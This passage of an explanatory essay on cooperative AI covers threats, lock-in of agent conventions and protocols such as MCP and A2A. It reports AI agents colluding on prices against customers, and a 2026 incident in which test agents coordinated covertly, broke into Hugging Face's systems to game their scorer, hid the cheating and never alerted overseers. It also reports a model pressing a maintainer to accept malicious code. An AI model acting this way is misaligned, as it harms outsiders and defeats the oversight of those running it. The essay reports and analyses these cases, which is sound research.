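Automatic threats are also hard to call off. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the country's leaders. Because it was largely automatic, it was a credible deterrent, but there would have been little chance of stopping it after a mistake. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the agents' owners a reason to prevent human intervention. Keeping a person involved does not always prevent mistakes. In 2003, an automated American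 missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted its assessment.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating with one another, and their customers pay for it. Suppose n sellers offer identical goods at the same cost, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all keep the price high, each gets 1/n of the total profit. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny gets all of the profit for one round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. With a chance d of another round, keeping the price high is at least as good if

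(1/n) / (1 − d) ≥ 1,

which means that d must be at least 1 − 1/n. Three sellers need a chance of about 0.67 and eight need 0.875. This is the same reasoning that let the pump agents cooperate when they expected to meet again.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game of this kind, all with the same wholesale costs and each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", by which it meant the sellers, not the customers. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

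The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge the same price. The important measure is how far the price stays above cost. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where there were two competing stations and by 9% across all areas with competition, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

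Groups can also exclude outsiders. In one of the simulations by Huang and colleagues, several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Two of them could end up favouring each other while the rest waited, though nobody had told them to. Instructions to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed to prevent this when the agents gained from colluding and nothing in the environment enforced the rule.

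This also matters for AI safety, because developers often use one AI system to check another, and the check works only if the two do not cooperate against the people relying on it.

### Unauthorised coordination in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity problems, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

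The agents did much of what the pairs of coding agents had failed to do. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and often waited when another agent asked them to, although some ignored such requests and got in the others' way. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

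In another case, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. The model also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers this case less serious than OpenAI's but classes both as collusion.

Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to pass the test. Many had problems that could not be solved in the required way. The agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. They already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators,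 adds in a summary that the agents tried to hide their cheating but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which attempts to look up solutions online were a main cause. Both accounts attribute the attack to the pursuit of a score. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some justified continuing on the grounds that others were already doing it.

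There is less agreement about how much the group changed its members. OpenAI says that messages from other agents influenced how agents behaved and reasoned, and describes one agent that paused before taking an unauthorised action until another agent told it to go ahead. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group may have mostly brought together agents that were already misbehaving. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's view that its multi-agent training was partly responsible.

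It is also unclear why some agents gave up their own chances. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three reasons: training had made them agreeable and so easy to persuade, they had learned from human accounts of self-sacrifice, or training had rewarded group success. A simpler explanation fits some cases. Agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves had little to lose, and Basu quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

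The investigation had limits. OpenAI defined the period it covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, the model made a number of errors, and the investigators cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them.

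Whatever the agents' motives, their behaviour shows that a willingness to help co-players does not necessarily extend to anyone else. At the well, an agent that gives something up to help its neighbour makes both farms better off. In OpenAI's test, the same generosity helped a group do things its members could not have done alone, at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Sorting abilities by their effect on everyone

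One response to these risks is differential progress, which means advancing the abilities that reliably help everyone ahead of those that are just as useful for harm. Clifton and Martin (2022) argued in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* that the Cooperative AI Foundation should adopt this approach, and that it would need a rigorous way to define and measure differential progress. The foundation now says it wants to favour capabilities that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments" over those that also help agents deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

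To apply this standard, researchers could choose a varied set of situations and compare everyone's total welfare in each one with and without the ability. An ability that raises the total in nearly every situation deserves priority, while one that raises it in some and lowers it in others is dual-use. The total has to include people who are affected but take no part, such as the customers in a pricing game. Because the total can rise even when one party loses, researchers would also need to look at who gains and who loses.

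Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identities so that reputation systems can work, instead of relying on commitment devices that anyone could misuse. A reputation can also make threats credible, but to earn it an agent has to carry out some threats even when doing so hurts it, and then escape punishment. That makes reputation harder to misuse than a device that can immediately bind an agent to any threat.

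Another proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk, called surrogate goals, would make threats less harmful. Suppose B's agent comes to care about a painted stone as much as it cares about the well. Farm A can then threaten to smash the stone instead, and if it carries out the threat, nobody loses anything of real value. But the stone must not be so easy to smash that it attracts many more threats.

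### A device for peaceful promises only

Restricting what commitment devices can do might make them safer. Suppose the farms use a registry that makes promises binding but accepts only promises of the form "I will hold back as long as you do." Without a device, both agents pump freely and the farms earn a total of 2. With the registry, both hold back and the total rises to 6. A device that accepted any commitment would also allow this agreement, but it would let the agents threaten to ruin the well. If they chose at random as described above, the farms' average total would be about 3.3, which is still better than having no device but loses most of the gain.

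The law already makes a similar distinction. Courts enforce contracts but typically won't let someone arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat.

Agents with an unrestricted device might also choose peaceful terms themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a commitment to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. At the well, an equal split gives each farm 3, which is better than the 1.67 it can expect from the contest of threats, so both agents have a reason to propose it. However, they must agree on what is fair. If each thinks its own farm deserves 3.5, they ruin the well because their demands add up to 7 and only 6 is available.

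### Whether the sorting survives a change of setting

Now suppose two sellers use the registry. Each pays 10 for an item that six customers value at 20 and four others value at 15. Competition pushes the price down to about 10, so all ten customers buy and gain 80 in total (6 × 10 + 4 × 5), while the sellers earn almost nothing. Each seller then registers a promise not to cut prices as long as the other doesn't, and both charge 19. Only six customers buy. The sellers earn 54 in total and the customers gain 6, so the total gain falls from 80 to 60.

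| Everyone's total welfare | No device | Peaceful promises only |
|---|---|---|
| Two farms at the well | 2 | 6 |
| Two sellers and their customers | 80 | 60 |

The promise has the same form in both cases and contains no threat against the other party. The sellers also face the same kind of dilemma as the farms. A registry that checked only the promise's wording and its signers' interests could not distinguish the two cases.

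A harmless promise can also make a threat more effective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Victims have more reason to pay if the criminals can credibly promise to restore the data. That promise would pass a test for peaceful terms, but it makes the extortion more profitable.

A restricted device may also leave its user defenceless. If only A's agent can bind itself to threats, farm B ends up with 1. B's agent could deter the threat by committing in advance never to accept less than 3, but a strict registry might reject that commitment too, because keeping it could mean letting the well be ruined. Whether a commitment is aggressive or defensive depends partly on what the other side can do.

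Transparency is similarly hard to classify as helpful or harmful. A country that can watch its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But being watched also makes threats more useful. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver can see it.

These examples suggest that it makes more sense to sort combinations of an ability and the rules for its use than to sort abilities alone. A registry could reject price agreements, much as competition law does, as well as threats, if somebody checked how each promise would affect outsiders. That check would need information about the setting that the promise does not contain, and it would not cover agents that used the same technique outside the registry. Hammond and colleagues accept that beneficial uses generally cannot be separated entirely from harmful ones, so differential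 progress can at best improve the balance between them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that its own research could make matters worse, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective. The center also cites the argument that some uses of idealised models of rationality in Cold War strategy did more harm than good.

Dispositions are no easier to sort into helpful and harmful than abilities are. As Anderson points out, developers want agents that keep to their assigned task when a group tries to draw them into something else. An agent like that might have ignored the message board in OpenAI's test. But in Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, the fight started because the agents were determined to finish their assigned tasks.

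## Why might these abilities have to be built before AI is embedded in decisions?

Companies are already deploying AI agents, while researchers are still working out which cooperative abilities are safe to build. Dafoe and colleagues write that "all else equal, earlier is better in cooperation research", because most cooperation rests on vocabularies, norms, precedents, protocols and institutions that already exist.

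The argument for building these abilities first is that agents cooperate mainly through shared arrangements that they inherit and could not invent on the spot. Two drivers who meet on a road, for example, do not negotiate which side to use. Such arrangements often settle early, before anyone asks which is best. Drivers in many places kept to one side before any law required it. Once most agents follow an arrangement, each does best by following it too, even if everyone would prefer another. Widespread use of AI could therefore fix poor arrangements in place, which would make work done beforehand worth more than the same work done afterwards.

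The argument for early work includes the qualifier "all else equal." Early work would be worth less if more capable systems learned to cooperate without special effort, or if there turned out to be plenty of time. Dafoe and colleagues gave the argument only two sentences, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### How a worse protocol can survive

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement persists because changing it has become too difficult or expensive, even if people know of a better one. It can happen even when each user could switch without expense or effort.

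Suppose agents exchange messages using either protocol A or protocol B. Each agent on A gets a benefit equal to the share of agents using A, while each agent on B gets twice the share using B. If 90% use A, an agent on A gets 0.9 by staying and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 by switching, so it stays. If a share b of agents use B, an agent gets 1 − b on A and 2b on B, so switching is better only when 2b > 1 − b, or b > 1/3. Until then, no agent switches on its own, although each would get 2 if they all switched together.

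| Share using B | Each A user gets | Each B user gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 100% | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last column shows why a gradual change is unattractive even to a planner. As agents move to B, the average falls at first, because fewer agents can deal with each other when the population is split. It returns to 1 only when two thirds have switched.

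The threshold is the same share of a small population as of a large one, but a small population is much easier to organise. If 30 of 300 agents are already on B, another 71 have to switch together, whereas if 300,000 of 3 million are on B, about 700,000 more have to. This is the main reason to think that choosing well early is easier than correcting a bad choice later.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's explanation of why popular technologies are hard to displace. People learn to use the popular product, they benefit from its other users, and producing it in bulk makes it cheaper, so a rival has to be far better to overcome these advantages. For example, suppose each user of protocol A gets a benefit equal to A's share of users, while each user of protocol B gets k times B's share. People would switch to B only if its share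 exceeded 1/(1 + k), so with 10% of users, B would have to be more than nine times as good as A would be at the same share.

The example probably exaggerates the problem by making all the users identical. Drawing on work by Thomas Schelling, Hila describes a party where nobody is dancing. One person is willing to start, a few will join once somebody has, and others wait for a crowd. Protocol users differ in the same way. If some agents' payoff from using B were 10 times B's share of users, they would earn 1.0 by switching when 10% use B, compared with 0.9 for staying. They would switch, and might bring B close enough to the threshold for others to follow.

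### What happened with earlier standards

The best-known historical case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that QWERTY had beaten better layouts because typists had learned it and offices had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the main rival, the Dvorak layout, was weak and came partly from Dvorak himself. A standard may last simply because it is good enough, so to show lock-in one has to show that the alternative was better.

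The internet's protocols fit the theory more closely. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, switched to the protocol the internet still uses. The network then connected only a few hundred computers, and the US Defense Department could order the change. In the 1990s engineers published a new addressing system, IPv6, because the existing one, IPv4, was running out of addresses. By then nobody could order everyone to switch. The two systems cannot communicate directly, and IPv4 is still widely used.

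Societies can still change an established convention if they are willing to make the effort. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in September 1967, twelve years after voters rejected the idea in a referendum and four years after parliament approved it.

Encrypted web connections spread without any such order. They became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates automatically and for free, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). This was easier than changing which side of the road people drive on, because browsers already handled both kinds of connection and each website could switch independently.

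These cases suggest that lock-in is worst when old and new systems cannot work together and nobody has the authority to switch everyone at once. Both conditions could hold for AI agents with different owners. The cases are too few to show how often lock-in happens.

### Agents that settle on conventions by themselves

People chose most of the standards described so far, but AI agents can also settle on shared choices that nobody designed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. They randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw every agent's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing, and no instruction to follow the majority.

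In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly each model followed the majority. Let m be the number of agents choosing the first option minus the number choosing the second, divided by the size of the group. The chance that an agent picks the first option is then roughly

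½ × [1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β is a number the researchers call the majority force. When 50 agents are split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. With β at 0.5, an agent joins the majority 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. With β at 3.75, it does so 82% of the time, so the majority soon grows.

Complete agreement requires the majority force, β, to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. As a result, Llama 3 70B agents could reach complete agreement only in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers split them by opinion and ran the process again, repeating this until the groups were small enough to agree. GPT-4 Turbo's estimated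 limit was about 1,000 agents, though the researchers could afford only one run at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, so large populations of today's agents may settle on shared choices more readily. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that individually aligned agents could end up in "stable, collectively misaligned states" by conforming. The experiment does not show this. It could not test whether agents would stick with a worse option, because neither option was better. Its agents could also see what every other agent had chosen, which few real agents can.

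Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave agents less information and a reason to agree. Agents from a group of 24 were paired at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Every population settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Agents nearly always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a mismatch.

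Once a convention had formed, it lasted indefinitely unless disturbed, except that groups of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one convention without any outside pressure. The researchers tested how well conventions resisted change by adding agents that always used an alternative letter. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Both letters earned the same reward, so a convention's resistance to change did not depend on how good it was.

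*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a follow-up study, complicates the case for acting early. It simulated much larger populations using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, repeated runs always produced the same convention. Above that size, the convention depends on the model's built-in tendencies, and early chance events make no difference. A poor convention could still become universal, but the remedy would be to change the models, not to guide their first few encounters.

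*In Search of Machine Normativity* also points out that Flint Ashery and colleagues supplied the reward for matching. The experiment therefore shows that agents can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for matching, but it doesn't show which conventions they would form for their own reasons. Real agents also don't usually meet at random. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how memory and the pattern of connections between agents affect whether they settle on one convention or split into local ones.

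In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list "emergent-norm formation and lock-in" among the risks of agents on the open internet. They mean that informal patterns can become hard to change once enough agents follow them, and can outlast the agents that started them. For example, agents that collude on prices might influence the reputation records and customs that newcomers learn from. The newcomers would then keep the arrangement going without having agreed to it. Reid and colleagues say that no one has yet seen agents shape their environment in this way at scale.

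### How far agents have spread

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues asked online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups how they used agents. Commercial agents were appearing in most industries, but organisations were still looking for good uses. Most agents wrote code, did research or managed calendars inside one organisation, where a person or a test could check the result. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from insurance documents or answering questions from a handbook.

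Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents from different departments, let alone different companies. Coding was a partial exception, since coding agents often start helper agents to work on parts of a task. But these helpers all serve the same principal. The market survey gives no figures for hiring or government, so it cannot show how much agents already influence decisions in those areas.

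Agents are beginning to cross organisational boundaries in shopping. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks can all see that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Consumers can also run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that can check in to flights and deal with customer service. Consumers don't need approval from a risk department, which helps these agents spread faster than company ones.

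Agents are also building some of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on tools that agents can find and use through a common protocol. The share of these tools that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

On this evidence, agents with different owners still seldom bargain with one another. This partly supports Dafoe and colleagues' argument, because most conventions for such dealings are still unsettled. But it also means nobody has observed the lock-in they fear among working agents.

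### Which protocols are becoming standard

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect an agent to tools and databases. Its main counterpart, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to one another. With A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can read the card and delegate tasks to it. Before A2A, developers had to write new code for each pair of systems they wanted to connect.

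Both protocols have spread quickly. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits. One project can download the same kit many times, so this is not a count of users, but it does show how much software now depends on the protocol. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

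In August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that keeps such standards from depending on a single company. It had 305 member organisations by October, less than a year after its launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The competition continues. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) lists several other agent protocols, including three that share the abbreviation ACP. An analyst she interviewed called the competition a "land grab". One newer proposal concerns how agents discover services, and Branscombe notes that whoever controls discovery influences which services agents can easily find.

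The leading protocols also leave out much of what agents need for cooperation. A2A standardises how agents find each other and hand over tasks, but not how they make conditional promises or divide gains fairly. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) still listed messaging between agents and agent identity as priorities for future releases. Reputations and contracts need dependable identities, and designers can still influence how agent identity works because it is not yet settled.

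### Can developers simply update the software?

The strongest objection to the argument for early work is that software is easier to change than a keyboard layout or a road. A company can update millions of agents overnight, so it can replace a poor convention as soon as somebody writes a better one.

MCP's history supports this, because its maintainers rebuilt the protocol's core when it was already in very wide use. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that it was designed for one application talking to a program on the same computer, with a connection that stayed open. That design suited large networks badly, so in July 2026 the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the continuous session, in the protocol's biggest update since its launch. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the new version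 closed some long-standing security holes but opened others. For instance, attackers may be able to tamper with the records that users' software now has to keep.

However, overnight updates do not solve the problem in the example of protocols A and B, where switching was already free and instant and agents stayed on A because others did. Updates help more when one company controls many agents. Suppose 10% of agents use B, and a company that runs another 25% switches all of its agents from A to B. Now 35% use B. The agents still on A get 0.65 and could get 0.70 by switching, so they follow, and everyone eventually gets 2. The company has to accept a temporary loss, because its agents drop from 0.9 to 0.7 until the others move.

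AI agents may outnumber the independent decision-makers behind them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If a few owners or suppliers control most agents, persuading them could be enough to change a convention, but they could also impose one that suits themselves.

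Updates can also leave old and new versions running side by side. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed the status "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and removed the label that older programs used to recognise a message's type. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* warns developers about mixed fleets, in which some agents send or expect the old format and others the new one. Maintainers also have reason to change a standard less freely as more people depend on it. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a move to two releases a year, partly because developers who build on MCP need to know when the specification will stop changing.

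The most important reply to the objection is that an update changes only the software. Suppose the two farms at the well have signed a contract that defines a breach by a particular meter's readings. A's owner can install a better pump agent tonight, but changing the contract takes both owners' signatures, and an owner who benefits from a flaw in it may refuse. If an insurer and a court also rely on those readings, they will need time to accept new ones.

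Habits can be just as persistent. Hila models people who must decide whether to check an AI system's work. Each person saves time by accepting it unchecked, but if everyone does so, shared standards of accuracy decline and everyone is worse off. This is a social dilemma like the one at the well, and a more accurate model would not necessarily end it, since better results give people even less reason to check. Hila thinks that institutions with stricter norms could prevent this, and treats such equilibria as stable only for a time. The paper offers a model but no measurements, so we don't know how persistent these habits are.

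Agents need institutions and legal rules as well as software. Reid and colleagues point out that the technical standards for verifiable agent identities are mature, but no widely trusted body exists to issue those identities. Engineers know how to build an emergency stop for automated markets, but it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after halting a system that many companies share. Reid and colleagues expect such infrastructure to be cheaper to assemble now, and "expensive or impossible to retrofit" once large populations of agents are operating.

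The evidence for the objection is currently stronger. MCP has already been rebuilt, while the claim that contracts and institutions will hold poor agent conventions in place rests on expert judgement and analogy with cases like Sweden's roads. But MCP mostly connects agents to tools, and a team of maintainers could decide on a new design. A convention about how agents divide gains or punish cheats might have no maintainers, and some parties would lose from changing it.

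### Leaving room for better methods

Dafoe and colleagues want the AI systems people deploy now to be forward compatible with later advances in cooperation, meaning that these systems can keep working alongside things people build after them.

In the example of the two protocols, suppose designers make a version of B whose users can also deal with A's users, on A's terms. An agent that uses only A can then reach everyone and gets 1 from each dealing. An agent with the new version gets 1 from each dealing with an A user and 2 from each dealing with another B user, or (1 − b) + 2b = 1 + b on average. If running both protocols lowers its payoff by 0.05, switching is better once b is above 0.05. The threshold falls from a third of all agents to one in twenty, and no agent loses contact with the others during the transition.

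For cooperation, this might mean leaving space in today's messages for kinds of promises not yet designed. Older agents that received such a promise would reply that they did not understand it instead of guessing. Contracts might also have a review date, so that a poor rule expires unless both sides renew it. MCP's new extensions framework and its policy for retiring old features do something similar for tools.

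Forward compatibility also answers the worry that early standards are set when people know least about what agents will need. If MCP's designers had also fixed rules for bargaining between agents at the start, they might have had to replace those too. The argument of Dafoe and colleagues therefore supports doing research early and keeping standards easy to change more than it supports settling the standards early.

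## Will AI systems learn to cooperate without special effort?

Early research on cooperation adds little if companies will build cooperative agents for their own reasons, or if capable models will learn to cooperate as they learn other skills. The University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports that Larson and her co-authors believed cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI.

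The commentary appeared before language models were in wide use, and part of its claim now looks wrong. Models that learn from human writing acquire some cooperative habits that nobody set out to teach. But further training for their own reward can erode these habits, as it did in the open models that Piche and colleagues trained.

### Aligned agents in existing institutions

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) argues that aligning one AI system with one person does not make society safe once many people have such systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that if researchers solved the problem of aligning one system with one person, there would be two obvious ways to build on existing institutions. People already know how to form firms and governments, and these organisations could use aligned AI just as individuals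 do. AI systems that represent individual people could also deal with one another in markets and democracies.

The two farms at the well, for example, might merge or join a water board that charges 2.5 for pumping freely. Once the fee exists, an aligned agent only has to notice that holding back earns its farm more, which requires no special cooperative ability.

Christiano called improving institutions one of the most important things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted AI to become relatively better at tasks that help to guide society. He and Critch therefore disagreed more about what kind of work cooperation needs than about whether it needs any.

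Critch answered that giving everybody a faithful assistant amounts to "turning up the volume" on each person's agency, which does not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a disaster. An AI system also has to fit into society, which requires a certain structure as well as the right goal. It should be transparent, and outsiders should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours.

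The well example shows why legibility matters. Suppose A's agent moves second and will copy whatever B's agent does, but B's agent cannot look inside it. B's agent assigns probability r to being copied, and otherwise expects A's agent to pump freely whatever B's agent does. Holding back then earns farm B an average of 3r, while pumping freely earns it 1. If r is below one third, B's agent pumps freely and A's agent does the same. Each farm earns only 1 because B's agent could not see that A's agent was willing to cooperate.

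Farm A would gain by making its agent easier to read, so the market might produce some legibility. Critch accepted that a very capable aligned system might redesign itself for this reason, but preferred to build systems that fit into society from the start. The incentive also depends on what the agent plans to do. A farm whose agent plans to pump freely earns 5 if B's agent trusts it, so that farm has a reason to keep its agent hard to read.

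Critch and Christiano also disagreed about speed. Critch expected AI systems to act too quickly for people to monitor, so other algorithms would have to hold them to account. He did not think current law was developed enough for this, and he called leaving the problem to future AI systems "a terrible idea" because people would be less able to check the answers. Christiano asked what would go wrong if existing institutions used AI themselves and coordinated most of what AI systems did. A regulator with its own AI could also work faster. Much depends on whether institutions would speed up as much as the activity they govern, but neither offered evidence on that.

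### What companies have a reason to build

A company that owns every agent in a team keeps all the gains from their cooperation. Suppose it costs 3 to develop a way for the pump agents to make conditional deals, which would raise each farm's earnings from 1 to 3. A company that owned both farms would gain 4, so it would pay for the development, but separate owners would gain only 2 each, so neither would pay alone. An AI developer could cover the cost by selling the ability to both farms for 1.75 each, so there is good reason to expect the market to supply some cooperation between owners.

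But customers pay according to what they gain, regardless of the effect on others. The two sellers who promised each other not to cut prices gained 54, so they would pay up to 54 for an ability that let them do this, even though it did more harm than good.

The incentive to train agents to cooperate seems strongest so far when they all work for one owner. Anthropic predicts that groups of agents that specialise and coordinate will find security flaws better than uncoordinated brute-force search. Anderson thinks AI companies have strong incentives to expand multi-agent training, but they have so far described only the training of subagents. Skill at working in a team may not transfer to dealing with other owners' agents, because a good subagent accepts the tasks it receives, while an agent must often refuse requests from another owner's agent.

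In 2020 Critch forecast which areas of research this kind of incentive would leave neglected. He gave each area two scores from 0 to 10, one for how much it helps prevent human extinction or comparable disasters, and one for how neglected it was or would be. He described the scores as entirely subjective.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
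|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and organisations responsible for AI's effects | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
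| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch expected companies to use multi-agent learning to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, preference learning to sell products and advertisements, and interpretability to speed up product development. He expected social choice to grow more slowly, as companies came under more pressure to make decisions that affect whole societies. Accountability was still a tiny field. About half of the progress in agent foundations came from one small institute, and he saw little sign of growth at universities.

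The forecast has four years left to run, and no measurement could settle whether a score of 4 was right. Critch expected research that helps machines cooperate to flourish, so he was not predicting that they would fail to cooperate. He feared that they would cooperate "at the exclusion of humans". Within multi-agent learning, he thought the most useful work was on getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which is also the work closest to the case of agents with different owners.

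Another reason to start such research before anyone will pay for it, according to Critch, is that governments rarely require what looks impossible. If a technique for making AI systems accountable is ten years away, a company can plausibly call a demand for it unreasonable, but that is harder to argue if the technique is only one year away.

### A market with sixty-nine owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that served different people. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents negotiated trades on the company's messaging system without a fixed protocol and without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Deals averaged about 4 on a scale where 4 meant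 fair to both sides, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

This supports Christiano's idea that AI systems can represent people in ordinary markets. It also shows some demand for cooperation between owners, at least among volunteers from an AI company. But the conditions were easy. The agents were all Claude models, and their owners were colleagues who would meet in person. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The agents had to find trades and agree on prices, which is easier than keeping a promise when they would gain by breaking it.

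The employees' agents also traded in three parallel markets that existed only for research. In two of the four markets, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another market.

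A better negotiating agent can reach extra deals that make both sides better off, but it can also get its owner a better price, which only moves money between buyer and seller. A market that rewards better negotiators rewards both abilities, so each owner has a reason to buy a stronger agent even if it creates no new gains.

The owners barely noticed the difference, rating deals by Opus at 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This favours Critch's side, because customers who cannot see that they are getting worse terms are unlikely to demand an agent or a market whose fairness they can check.

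### Training for a world that does not respond

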